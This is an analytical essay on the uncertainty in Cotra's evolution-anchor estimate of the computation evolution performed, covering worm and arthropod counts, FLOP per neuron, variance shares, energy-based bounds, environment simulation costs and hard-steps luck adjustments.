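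A 15% uncertainty is too narrow for the number of worms living in soil. The census covers only the top 15 centimetres and leaves out the litter layer, where worms are often abundant in the tropics. Extraction can also miss more than half the worms in a sample. Both problems make the count too low. If extraction missed half the worms everywhere, the true figure for surface soils would be about 9 × 10^20. The model explained only 43% of the variation in samples not used to train it, so its estimates for individual places are imprecise, though these errors partly cancel in a global sum.

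The number of worms in the sea is much less certain, because measured densities on the seafloor vary widely. *Changes in Nematode Communities in Different Physiographic Sites of the Condor Seamount* reports averages of about 159 to 341 worms per 10 square centimetres on and around an Atlantic seamount. *Different Oceanographic Regimes in the Vicinity of the Antarctic Peninsula* reports averages of 2,751 to 5,532 off Antarctica. The ocean floor covers about 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, so it would hold 6 × 10^19 worms at the lowest of these densities and 2 × 10^21 at the highest.

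The high figure is probably much too high. *Global Patterns and Predictions of Seafloor Biomass Using Random Forests* (Wei, Rowe and colleagues, 2010) reports the most seafloor life near the poles and along productive coasts, and the least on the abyssal plains in the middle of the oceans. A separate check also supports the low figure. *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 million tonnes of carbon in marine nematodes and a median worm of 1.8 × 10^-7 grams of carbon. Dividing the total by the median gives about 8 × 10^19 worms, although the biomass is uncertain by a factor of ten.

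Getting better numbers would require far more sampling. Wei and colleagues noted that nobody had sampled the smaller seafloor animals comprehensively, even across a single ocean basin. According to *Cosmopolitanism and Biogeography of the Genus Manganonema*, the deep sea makes up about 91% of the ocean floor, but studies of nematode diversity there had covered only 60 to 70 square metres in all.

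Even so, the present-day total is fairly well constrained, because the soil count sets a minimum. The lowest figures for soil and sea add up to 5 × 10^20 worms and the highest to 3 × 10^21, a range of 0.8 orders of magnitude.

The larger uncertainty is about the past, because Cotra needs an average over hundreds of millions of years but has counts only for the present. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If worms live two weeks, a steady population of 10^21 over 600 million years comes to about 2 × 10^31 worms, near the bottom of Baum's range. Reaching the top would take a steady population of 6 × 10^29 creatures with the same lifespan, which is plausible only if bacteria count as creatures. Baum's range is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty about animals, though it does show how imprecise such estimates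 can be.

Averaging over time limits how far the estimate can fall. If today's population is 10^21, the average could be 10^20 only if worms were almost absent for nine-tenths of the period. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that worm numbers depend heavily on the carbon content of the soil, so soil worms were probably scarce before plants spread over the land, less than 500 million years ago. But removing all soil worms from the first 150 million years of a 600-million-year history lowers their average by only a quarter, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. Changes in climate may have mattered more. The median density today is 81 worms per 100 grams of soil in hot deserts and 2,329 in tundra, a factor of 29.

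The average can rise more easily, because a short period of great abundance is enough to raise it. If the population had been 100 times larger for a tenth of the time, the average would be about 11 times larger. Nobody has evidence of such a period or counts that rule it out. A half-width of 1 order of magnitude for the population therefore seems reasonable, and most of it comes from ignorance of the past.

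### Computation per animal

Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about one operation per synapse per second, or 33 FLOP/s for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*.

Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models need between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying by 302 neurons gives 3 × 10^2 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per worm. This range spans ten orders of magnitude, five times as many as the population range.

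Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s is near the bottom of this range, 1.5 orders of magnitude above the lowest value and 8.5 below the highest. Using the middle of the range, 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, would raise her total from 10^41 to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. So someone who uses the full range to express uncertainty should also raise the central estimate. An interval of ±5 orders of magnitude around 10^4 would extend down to 0.1 FLOP/s for an entire worm, which none of these models supports.

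Research on the human brain suggests a narrower range. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of estimating the requirement:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does
- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, that artificial systems can already imitate
- using the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing information to set an upper limit
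- using the amount of communication within the brain, which he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, two orders of magnitude either side of 10^15, is enough to match human performance. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that those he spoke to may have favoured low figures.

His range can be scaled to a worm by synapses or by neurons. With 3 × 10^14 synapses in a human brain, the range corresponds to between 0.03 and 300 operations per synapse per second. A worm with 7,500 synapses would then need between 2 × 10^2 and 2 × 10^6 FLOP/s, and Cotra's figure is near the middle of that range. Scaling by neurons gives 3 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which also spans four orders of magnitude but is about a hundred times higher, because a human neuron has far more synapses than a worm's.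 Synapses seem the better basis, since they account for much of the computation in a detailed simulation.

Four orders of magnitude may still be too narrow. Carlsmith gives a chance of under 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. If that chance were exactly 10%, a log-normal with a median of 10^15 FLOP/s would have a 90% interval of ±7.7 orders of magnitude. His uncertainty could be much smaller, because he gives only an upper limit for the chance, but he clearly doesn't mean his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to contain every serious possibility.

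Facts about worms affect the estimate much less than these modelling questions. For example, nearly 39% of the worms in the soil census live in boreal forests and tundra, where the ground is frozen for part of the year. If their nervous systems stop for six months of each year, the estimated computation by soil worms falls by about a fifth, or 0.09 orders of magnitude.

### Shares of variance

An input's share of the variance is its squared half-width divided by the sum of all three squared half-widths. The half-widths in the table are assumptions, and the calculation treats each as half of a 90% interval for an independent, log-normal input. Only the half-width for computation per animal changes between rows, while time stays at 0.1 orders of magnitude and population at 1.

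| What the computation per animal may include | Its half-width (orders) | Half-width of the total (orders) | Time's share | Population's share | Computation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed neuron model | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8% | 79% | 20% |
| Anything from groups of neurons to simple neurons | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3% | 31% | 69% |
| Every model in Shulman and Bostrom's range | 5 | 5.1 | 0.04% | 4% | 96% |

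In the middle row, the squares are 0.01, 1 and 2.25, which add up to 3.26, so computation's share is 2.25 ÷ 3.26, or 69%. A half-width of 1.5 orders around 10^4 FLOP/s runs from about 300 to 300,000 FLOP/s, or from 1 to 1,000 per neuron. This range covers models of groups of neurons and the simplest models of single neurons, but not models with more electrical detail. In the bottom row, the squares are 0.01, 1 and 25, and computation's share is 25 ÷ 26.01, or 96%. With Carlsmith's ±2 orders, its share would be 80%.

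The top row assumes a fixed model, such as one operation per synapse per second, so the remaining uncertainty in computation per animal is how many synapses the typical small animal has and how active they are. If that uncertainty has a half-width of 0.5 orders of magnitude, population is the dominant input. If the level of neural detail can also vary, enough to raise the half-width above 1 order of magnitude, computation per animal contributes more than population.

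Whether the level of detail should vary in the estimate depends on the question. A programmer who asks how much computation a simulation with simple neurons would take has already fixed the level of detail, and should focus on the uncertainty in worm counts. Someone who asks how much computation nervous systems performed needs to know how much of the biology does useful computing. Nobody knows that, so their estimate has to keep the wide range for level of detail.

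The shares also indicate how much research on each input could narrow the total. In the middle row, learning the exact population would reduce the half-width of the total from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 1.5, while learning the exact computation per animal would reduce it to 1.0. In the bottom row, learning the exact number of worms that ever lived would reduce it only from 5.1 to 5.0.

These results also depend on the width assumed for population. If the estimate of the average population over the past could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the half-width would be 2 orders of magnitude. Population would then account for 64% of the variance in the middle row, but still only 14% in the bottom row. Time accounts for less than 1% in every case, and no plausible date for the first neurons would change that.

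The shares are the same whether the three half-widths describe 90% intervals or the full ranges of log-uniform distributions, because the standard deviations are proportional to the widths in both cases. The shares would change if the widths were of different kinds, such as a 90% interval for one input and a full range for another.

### Adding up groups of animals

The calculation so far has used one population and one rate, but the true total is a sum over every kind of animal. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, and Shulman and Bostrom's insects have 10^24. If both counts are right and each neuron does the same amount of computing, an estimate based on nematodes alone leaves out more than three-quarters of the total.

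Leaving a group out of the total causes a modest error on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the total falls short by log₁₀(1 + r), where r is the omitted amount divided by the amount counted. The shortfall is 0.04 orders of magnitude if r is 0.1, 0.3 if the omitted group is as large as the rest combined, and 1 if it is nine times as large. Here, omitting the insects lowers the total by 0.64 orders of magnitude, and omitting the nematodes lowers it by 0.11. The largest term therefore nearly determines the total's order of magnitude, and smaller terms matter little unless there are many of them.

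Newer counts change which term is the largest. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. They found about 10^19 arthropods in soils, uncertain by a factor of two, and very few in comparison above ground. This matches Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19, but more than 95% of the animals are tiny mites and springtails, which are very unlikely to have as many neurons as a fruit fly. All other soil arthropods, including ants, termites and beetles, number at most 5 × 10^17. There are about 5 × 10^16 ants, so at 250,000 neurons each they have only about 10^22 neurons in total.

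The sea may make up the difference. Tekwa and colleagues list 940 million tonnes of carbon in marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans, and a median animal mass of 7 × 10^-6 grams, which implies about 1.3 × 10^20 animals. Reducing Suffering gives a guess of only about 10^18 copepods, marked with a question mark, so the number of these animals is very uncertain.

The table combines these counts. The figure of 3,000 neurons for the smallest arthropods is an assumption based on Shulman and Bostrom's remark that most small insects may have a few thousand.

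| Group | Alive at a time | Neurons per animal | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine arthropods | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3,000 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 302 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Larger soil arthropods, including insects | up to 5 × 10^17 | 10^5 | up to 5 × 10^22 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^22 |
| People today | 8 × 10^9 | just under 10^11 | 8 × 10^20 |

The sum is about 8 × 10^23 neurons, 0.4 orders of magnitude more than nematodes alone. Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high estimate of 10^25 is about 13 times larger. Fish would add little to the sum. Reducing Suffering gives a count of up to 10^15 fish or more, and at 10^7 neurons each, roughly the number in a zebrafish, 10^15 fish would have 10^22 neurons.

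But counting neurons understates the computation done by larger brains. At Cotra's rates, a human neuron does about 10^4 operations per second and a worm neuron 33, so people today nearly match the nematodes' computation with about a 400th of the neurons. Crustacean and insect neurons may also have more synapses than a worm's. If they do ten times as much computation per neuron, the total rises to 17 times the nematodes' contribution, or 1.2 orders of magnitude above it. Leaving out a group that does about as much computation as the nematodes lowers the total by less than an order of magnitude, but the arthropods may do much more than that.

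Errors in minor groups can raise the total much more than they can lower it. If a group supplies 1% of the estimated total, removing it entirely lowers the total by only 1%, but if its contribution was underestimated by a factor of 1,000, the true total is about eleven times the estimate. A list of animals with many poorly known groups therefore leaves more room for the true total to be above the estimate than below it.

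Summing can also narrow the spread slightly. If two groups have the same median and independent 90% intervals of ±1 order of magnitude, the larger contribution has a 90% interval from 0.46 orders below that median to 1.19 above it, so it is 1.65 orders wide instead of 2. The sum's interval narrows similarly, because the total is very low only if both groups are low at once.

Adding more groups averages out only the errors that are independent between groups, such as mistakes in a soil survey and in a plankton survey. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of neuron model, which multiplies every row of the table by roughly the same factor. Going from simple neurons to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons raises the estimated computation of worms, crustaceans and people by about three orders of magnitude. The choice of neuron model therefore remains the largest source of uncertainty in the sum.

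### Body size and abundance

Replacing Cotra's 10^21 nematodes with Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects lowers the population by 2 orders of magnitude but raises the neurons per animal by 2.5, so the total number of neurons rises by only 0.5 orders of magnitude.

This partial cancellation occurs because small animals are generally more numerous. Tekwa and colleagues compared the sizes and total masses of all free-living groups of organisms, from bacteria to giant sequoias. They found that abundance falls roughly as body mass to the power −0.9 (−0.80 on land and −0.96 in the sea). An exponent of −1 would mean that every size class has the same total mass.

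Larger animals also have more neurons. Van den Hoogen and colleagues' figures imply that an average soil nematode contains about 7 × 10^-8 grams of carbon. An average soil ant has a dry mass of 0.84 milligrams, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, and about half of that is carbon. The ant therefore contains about 6,000 times as much carbon as the worm and has about 800 times as many neurons, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.77. Comparing the worm with a human gives the same exponent. Three species are too few to establish a law, but they give a rough idea of the exponent.

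If the typical animal is ten times heavier than expected, there should be about an eighth as many animals, each with about six times as many neurons, so the total number of neurons falls by only about a quarter. Population and computation per animal are therefore negatively correlated, which narrows the spread of their product.

Suppose the mass of the typical animal has a half-width of 1 order of magnitude. This alone gives the population a half-width of 0.9 orders and the neurons per animal a half-width of 0.77. Adding these in quadrature gives 1.18 orders for their product, but the two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the correct half-width is 0.9 − 0.77, or 0.13 orders.

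The effect on the full calculation is smaller because most of the uncertainty has other causes. With half-widths of 0.1, 1 and 1.5 orders, the body-size link gives population and computation a correlation of −0.46. The sum of squares becomes

3.26 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.77 = 1.87,

and the half-width of the total falls from 1.8 orders to 1.4. In ordinary terms, the uncertainty is a factor of 23 either way instead of 64. With a half-width of 5 orders for computation, the same link only reduces the total from 5.1 orders to 5.0, since knowing an animal's size does not help anyone choose a neuron model.

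The link also changes each input's share of the variance, which is easiest to see when body mass is treated as a separate input. In the 1.5-order case, computation per animal given body mass then contributes 88% of the variance, population given body mass contributes 10%, and body mass and time contribute about 1% or less each. Much of the apparent uncertainty about population was uncertainty about which animal to count, which largely cancels out.

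The exact exponents are doubtful for several reasons. Tekwa and colleagues calculate abundance by dividing biomass by body size, and they note that this division itself produces part of the steep downward slope. Their biomass estimates are uncertain by one to two orders of magnitude and include plants and microbes, which have no neurons. Biomass is uneven across sizes, with peaks at bacteria and large plants and a trough between them that contains the sizes of most small animals. The data also describe only the present.

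The cancellation applies only to uncertainty about the typical animal's size, and Cotra's calculation fixes that animal as a nematode. Errors in counting nematodes are uncorrelated with errors in estimating how much computation each one did. If a soil survey missed half the worms, for example, that would be no reason to revise the estimate of computation per worm.

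## How far the choice of method moves the answer

Every estimate so far has multiplied a number of animals or neurons by a rate of computation. One can also start from energy, because computing uses energy and the Earth receives a well-measured amount of it from the sun:

total FLOP = energy available × FLOP per joule.

This formula needs no count of worms, but the question of how much computation a nervous system does comes back in the second factor.

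### Erdil's estimate from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil made an estimate of this kind, and Ahuja and Schmidt report its steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erdil converted joules into operations with Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, this is 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the energy budget would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four downward corrections.

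| Correction | Orders removed | Left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at 300 K, not 3 K | 2 | 10^45 erasures |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Real systems use far more than the minimum energy | 4 to 5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

Over a billion years this comes to between 10^43 and 10^46 FLOP. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in total, and in the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* calls that figure "sufficiently big to be safe". It is an upper bound, so it is consistent with Cotra's 10^41, which is four orders of magnitude lower.

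Together, the second and third corrections imply that a FLOP takes between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules. The human brain provides a check on this range. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, which is near the middle. Computer chips use more energy per FLOP. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives about 10^-11 joules for the latest processors, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 10^-19 joules for a 32-bit operation.

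One commenter on Erdil's post objected that brains and chips are well within a factor of 10,000 of the physical limit, because reliable switching takes about 50 times the Landauer minimum, wiring uses most of the energy, and a single synaptic event consists of a great many elementary steps. If that is right, Erdil should have assumed more erasures per FLOP and less inefficiency. But the estimate depends only on the product of these two corrections, so raising one and lowering the other by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

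The last correction is too small if the aim is a best guess. Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues estimate in *The Metabolic Rate of the Biosphere and its Components* that all organisms that don't photosynthesize use about 110 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). That is about a thousandth of the Earth's energy budget of about 127,000 terawatts, and microbes use most of the 110 terawatts. At the brain's efficiency, 110 terawatts for 600 million years would be enough for 10^44 FLOP.

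An estimate for animals alone is much lower. In Hoehler and colleagues' measurements, mostly on animals, the typical resting power use is 0.012 watts per gram of carbon. By the counts in the previous section, the world's nematodes and marine arthropods contain about 10^15 grams of carbon, so they use about 12 terawatts at rest. If 1% to 10% of this powers nervous systems as efficient as a human brain, those nervous systems would perform 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or about 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP over 600 million years.

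Cotra's figure is at the bottom of that range. The agreement somewhat supports her population estimate, because energy limits how many animals can live at once, but it doesn't support her figure for computation per animal, since both calculations assume about 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain.

### A ceiling below 10^41

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's conversion was far too generous and looked for a tighter bound. They reasoned that a joule used by a human yields more computation than the average joule reaching the Earth, so applying human efficiency to the energy budget should give an upper bound. In one version, they divide the energy budget by the energy a human brain uses per FLOP. The other, which they call the caloric approach, counts all the energy a person eats, not just the brain's share, and so gives a lower figure. Their results, in FLOP, are as follows.

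| Approach | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Human calories | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Brain energy | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |

The summary and the table in Ahuja and Schmidt's report do not quite match. The table gives 1.67 × 10^40 as the caloric upper bound, but they advise readers to use 1.79 × 10^40. The digits 1.79 also appear in the lower bound and the best guess of the same row, so this looks like a copying error. They also say that the two human-based upper bounds are 4 to 6 orders of magnitude below the Landauer one, but the table gives 6.0 and 6.6. The best guesses differ by 3.8 and 4.5 orders, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons. They labelled the summary an unpolished draft when they published it.

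These slips are harmless, but the upper bounds have a more serious problem. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy per FLOP. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, that energy would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than three million times their upper bound of 6 × 10^40. At 10^12 FLOP/s, the lowest estimate they cite, it would still give 2 × 10^44.

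The published figures must therefore include a large reduction that the report does not describe, presumably in the energy. A person uses about 100 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s per person, the caloric ceiling of 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP corresponds to 1.7 × 10^27 joules. Spread over a billion years, this is an average of 0.05 terawatts for all animals. That is too low to be a ceiling, because the eight billion people alive today use 0.8 terawatts between them, and nematodes and marine arthropods use over 200 times the supposed maximum.

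Even if the energy figure were right, the ceiling would be uncertain, because it is proportional to the estimated rate of the brain's computation. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that published estimates of that rate range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra's total is six times their caloric ceiling, so a brain rate ten times higher would lift the ceiling above Cotra's total. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold.

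If brains do ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, worms probably do too, and her total rises along with the ceiling. A correctly calculated energy ceiling could therefore still show that the assumed population is too large, but the absolute number of operations would remain as uncertain as before.

The premise that nothing on Earth computes more efficiently than a brain also depends on what counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute points out that the biosphere as a whole, including the chemical networks inside cells, computes orders of magnitude more per joule of sunlight than current supercomputers do. Someone who counts those networks can't assume that the brain's efficiency is an upper limit.

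### The cost of an environment

Energy estimates concern the computation evolution performed, rather than the computation needed to rerun it. Sempere objects that a simulated neuron needs something to respond to, so a rerun would also have to compute the world around the animals, just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

Sempere offered two reference points: the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and simulations of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt turned these into totals by assuming the hardware runs for a billion years, which they round to 10^16 seconds. That gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The second figure is too high for the atmosphere alone, because the machine simulated weather faster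 than real time, taking 1,518 seconds per simulated day. At 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, a billion years of weather takes about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The computation for the environment is added to the neural computation, whereas the inputs in earlier sections multiply each other. Adding 4 × 10^29 to 10^41 changes the total by a few parts in a trillion. If the environment took a billion times more computation, it would add only 0.4%. Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere quotes, suggested a scale for judging such additions: an addition of 10% of the original total is within the model's precision, one equal to the total is concerning, one ten times the total is a mistake, and one 10^10 times the total is a disaster.

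Modern simulations are far more detailed but still need little computation by this standard. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, oceans, land, vegetation and carbon cycle on a 1.25-kilometre grid. Using 20,480 graphics processors, they simulated 145.7 days per day of running time. Hardware of that size has a nominal speed of roughly 10^18 FLOP/s, so each simulated second took at most 7 × 10^15 FLOP, and a billion years would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

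Simulating the environment in finer detail takes much more computation. To compare models, Klocke and colleagues assume that computation grows with the cube of the refinement, so halving the grid spacing takes eight times as much. Under that assumption, the spacing could shrink to about 1.6 metres before the environment took as much computation as Cotra's neurons. A one-millimetre grid, which is still coarse for a nematode, would take 4 × 10^50 FLOP and make the neurons' share of the total negligible.

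A commenter on the forum version of Sempere's post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, worked in the other direction and asked how good a simulated environment could be without adding much to the total. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment raises the total by only 0.15 orders of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Each 10-metre by 10-metre square would then have 10^12 FLOP/s for its physics, about what a good graphics card provides.

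Sempere was not sure that the world divides neatly into squares, because animals and objects cross between them and the whole has to stay consistent. The commenter's estimate also depends on which animals need detailed surroundings. The same budget leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s for the surroundings of each nematode. Giving every nematode 10^11 FLOP/s of physics and graphics would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that nematodes matter that much and preferred to use the budget for human-sized creatures.

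In a passage another commenter quotes, Cotra also considers the environment. She observes that video games and the programs that play them take similar amounts of computation, and thinks the environment is unlikely to dominate. If simulating the environment took as much computation as everything else in her estimate, her total would double. Her view is reasonable for a best guess but less convincing for an upper bound, which should be acceptable even to people who doubt that an environment needing so little computation is enough. As one reader argued, a generous upper bound should keep the complications of real evolution instead of assuming them away.

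*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* keeps nearly all of them. It argues that natural selection acts on DNA through the whole organism, so the activity of neurons has no special status compared with the heart, the gut or the weather, and the simulation should work at the level of molecules. The calculation is

10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for everything else × 10^16 s × 1 operation per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP.

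The post itself gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error. Both figures are too low for a real molecular simulation, which typically advances in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. One operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

Evolution cannot have performed even 10^60 operations, if an operation means erasing a bit, because all the energy in the Earth's budget for a billion years could erase at most 10^54 bits at 300 K. The figure instead measures how much computation a digital computer would need to simulate matter, which behaves as it does without calculating anything. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone needs such a detailed simulation, and they expect an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

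### Savings from better engineering

Shulman and Bostrom think a designer might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, partly by avoiding the waste on parasites and lethal mutations. They also note that deadly environments shorten lives, which leaves less time to benefit from learning. Intelligence uses energy and delays maturity, so selection may work against it even where it is useful. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that no small change improves, whereas an engineer could notice this and set a series of gradually harder tests.

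These savings can't be subtracted from every estimate of the total. Taking 25 orders of magnitude from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^16. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the top of Coefficient Giving's rating for a V100 chip, one V100 could do that in under two minutes, which is implausibly little computation for evolving human intelligence. Taking 25 orders from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, leaves 3 × 10^26, about the size of a large training run in 2025.

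The more unnecessary detail a starting total includes, the further it can be reduced. Simplifying elaborate neuron models can lower a total by several orders of magnitude, but the 10^41 figure already includes that simplification. The reduction and the starting total are therefore positively correlated. Because one is subtracted from the other on a logarithmic scale, the result is less uncertain than it would be if they were independent.

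### Allowing for luck

Earlier, assuming that a planet like Earth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing intelligence raised the estimate from 10^41 to 10^44. Erdil worries that this adjustment has no upper limit, because in an infinite universe that chance could be arbitrarily small.

The comments on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* contain a way to limit the damage. One reader suggested that running one computation for longer achieves more than running many short ones side by side and keeping the best. Erdil found that a model by the economist Robin Hanson makes this precise. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in time T is then approximately

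P = c × T^n,

where c is a small constant. Doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^n. From Hanson's estimates, Erdil took the chance for a single planet to be about 10^-20, so the time has to grow by a factor of about 10^(20/n) before success becomes likely.

The factor is 100 with ten steps, the number Erdil used, which raises Cotra's total to 10^43 FLOP. It is about 2,000 with six steps and about 5 million with three. Ahuja and Schmidt give six as Hanson's estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They also report Erdil's conclusion that the adjustment is likely to be within six orders of magnitude. Separate reruns on 10^20 planets would instead take 10^61 FLOP. The assumed odds are the same, but the total is higher because each rerun has to repeat the hard steps already completed.

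The adjustment may not be needed, because it matters only if a hard step occurred after the first nervous systems. In Hanson's model, the hard steps on a successful planet are equally spaced on average, hundreds of millions of years apart. The transition from apes to humans took only a few million years, which is too fast for a hard step. If everything important about general intelligence appeared during that transition, evolution was not especially lucky in producing it. A commenter added that octopuses, birds and humans became fairly intelligent independently, although all three inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so this is little evidence of how hard neurons were to evolve.

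The hard-steps model is also in dispute. It comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 work, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) updates the number of steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's basic assumptions with evidence on how life and the Earth's surface changed together, and proposes that the origin of human-like beings was more predictable than the model implies. If so, the factor for luck could be close to one.

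### Separate scenarios instead of one wide curve

Some of these choices are matters of definition, so it makes no sense to treat them as extra uncertainty and widen the bell curve around 10^41. For example, no discovery could settle whether chemical reactions in a worm's gut count as computation, so assigning a 30% probability to "yes" would be meaningless. An author has to choose a definition or give a separate total for each.

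Other choices depend on facts, such as whether intelligence can evolve in a simple environment. Probabilities are appropriate for these choices, but the possible answers may be far apart with little between them. A weighted mixture keeps the answers separate by giving each scenario its own distribution and a probability. The overall chance of any result is the average of its chances under the scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Cotra combined her anchors this way, but used a single curve within the evolution anchor.

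Take two scenarios for the computation needed to rerun evolution. In the first, engineers can save nothing and the median is 10^41 FLOP. In the second, they can save ten orders of magnitude and the median is 10^31. Each is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 order, and each has a probability of 50%. For weights p and 1 − p, the variance of the mixture's logarithm is

σ² = p σ_1² + (1 − p) σ_2² + p(1 − p)(m_1 − m_2)²,

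where m_1 and m_2 are the means of the two logarithms. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 + 25 = 26, so the standard deviation is 5.1 orders. A single log-normal with the same mean and standard deviation is centred on 10^36, and it gives very different answers.

| | Mixture of two scenarios | Single log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Within one order of 10^36 | 1 in 30,000 | 16% |
| Below 10^33 | 49% | 28% |
| Above 10^44 | 0.07% | 6% |
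| 90% interval | 10^29.7 to 10^42.3 | 10^27.6 to 10^44.4 |

The single curve peaks at 10^36, a value that neither scenario supports. It also gives too much probability to totals above 10^44, which are almost certainly too high under both scenarios.

Readers can also adjust a mixture more easily. Someone who gives the first scenario 80% probability need only change the weights, which moves the median to 10^40.7, close to the middle of that scenario. The matching single curve would have a median of 10^39. Evidence about nematodes would move both scenarios together, while evidence about engineering would change only their weights or the size of the saving.

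One wide curve is adequate when the scenarios overlap enough. Two equally likely bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. In the example they are ten apart. If savings of 3, 7 or 12 orders of magnitude were as believable as 0 or 10, the gap between the peaks would fill in, and something like Cotra's five-order spread would describe the uncertainty fairly well.

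The choice between a mixture and a single log-normal matters most for remote possibilities. Shulman and Bostrom describe a Hard Intelligence scenario, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level minds. Suppose someone gives this scenario a 1% chance, takes it to mean 10^1000 separate reruns of evolution, and otherwise expects 10^41 FLOP. The mixture's median stays close to 10^41 FLOP. A single log-normal with the same mean and standard deviation on the log scale would be centred on 10^51 FLOP, with a standard deviation of almost 100 orders of magnitude, and would give a 30% chance that rerunning evolution takes less than one operation.
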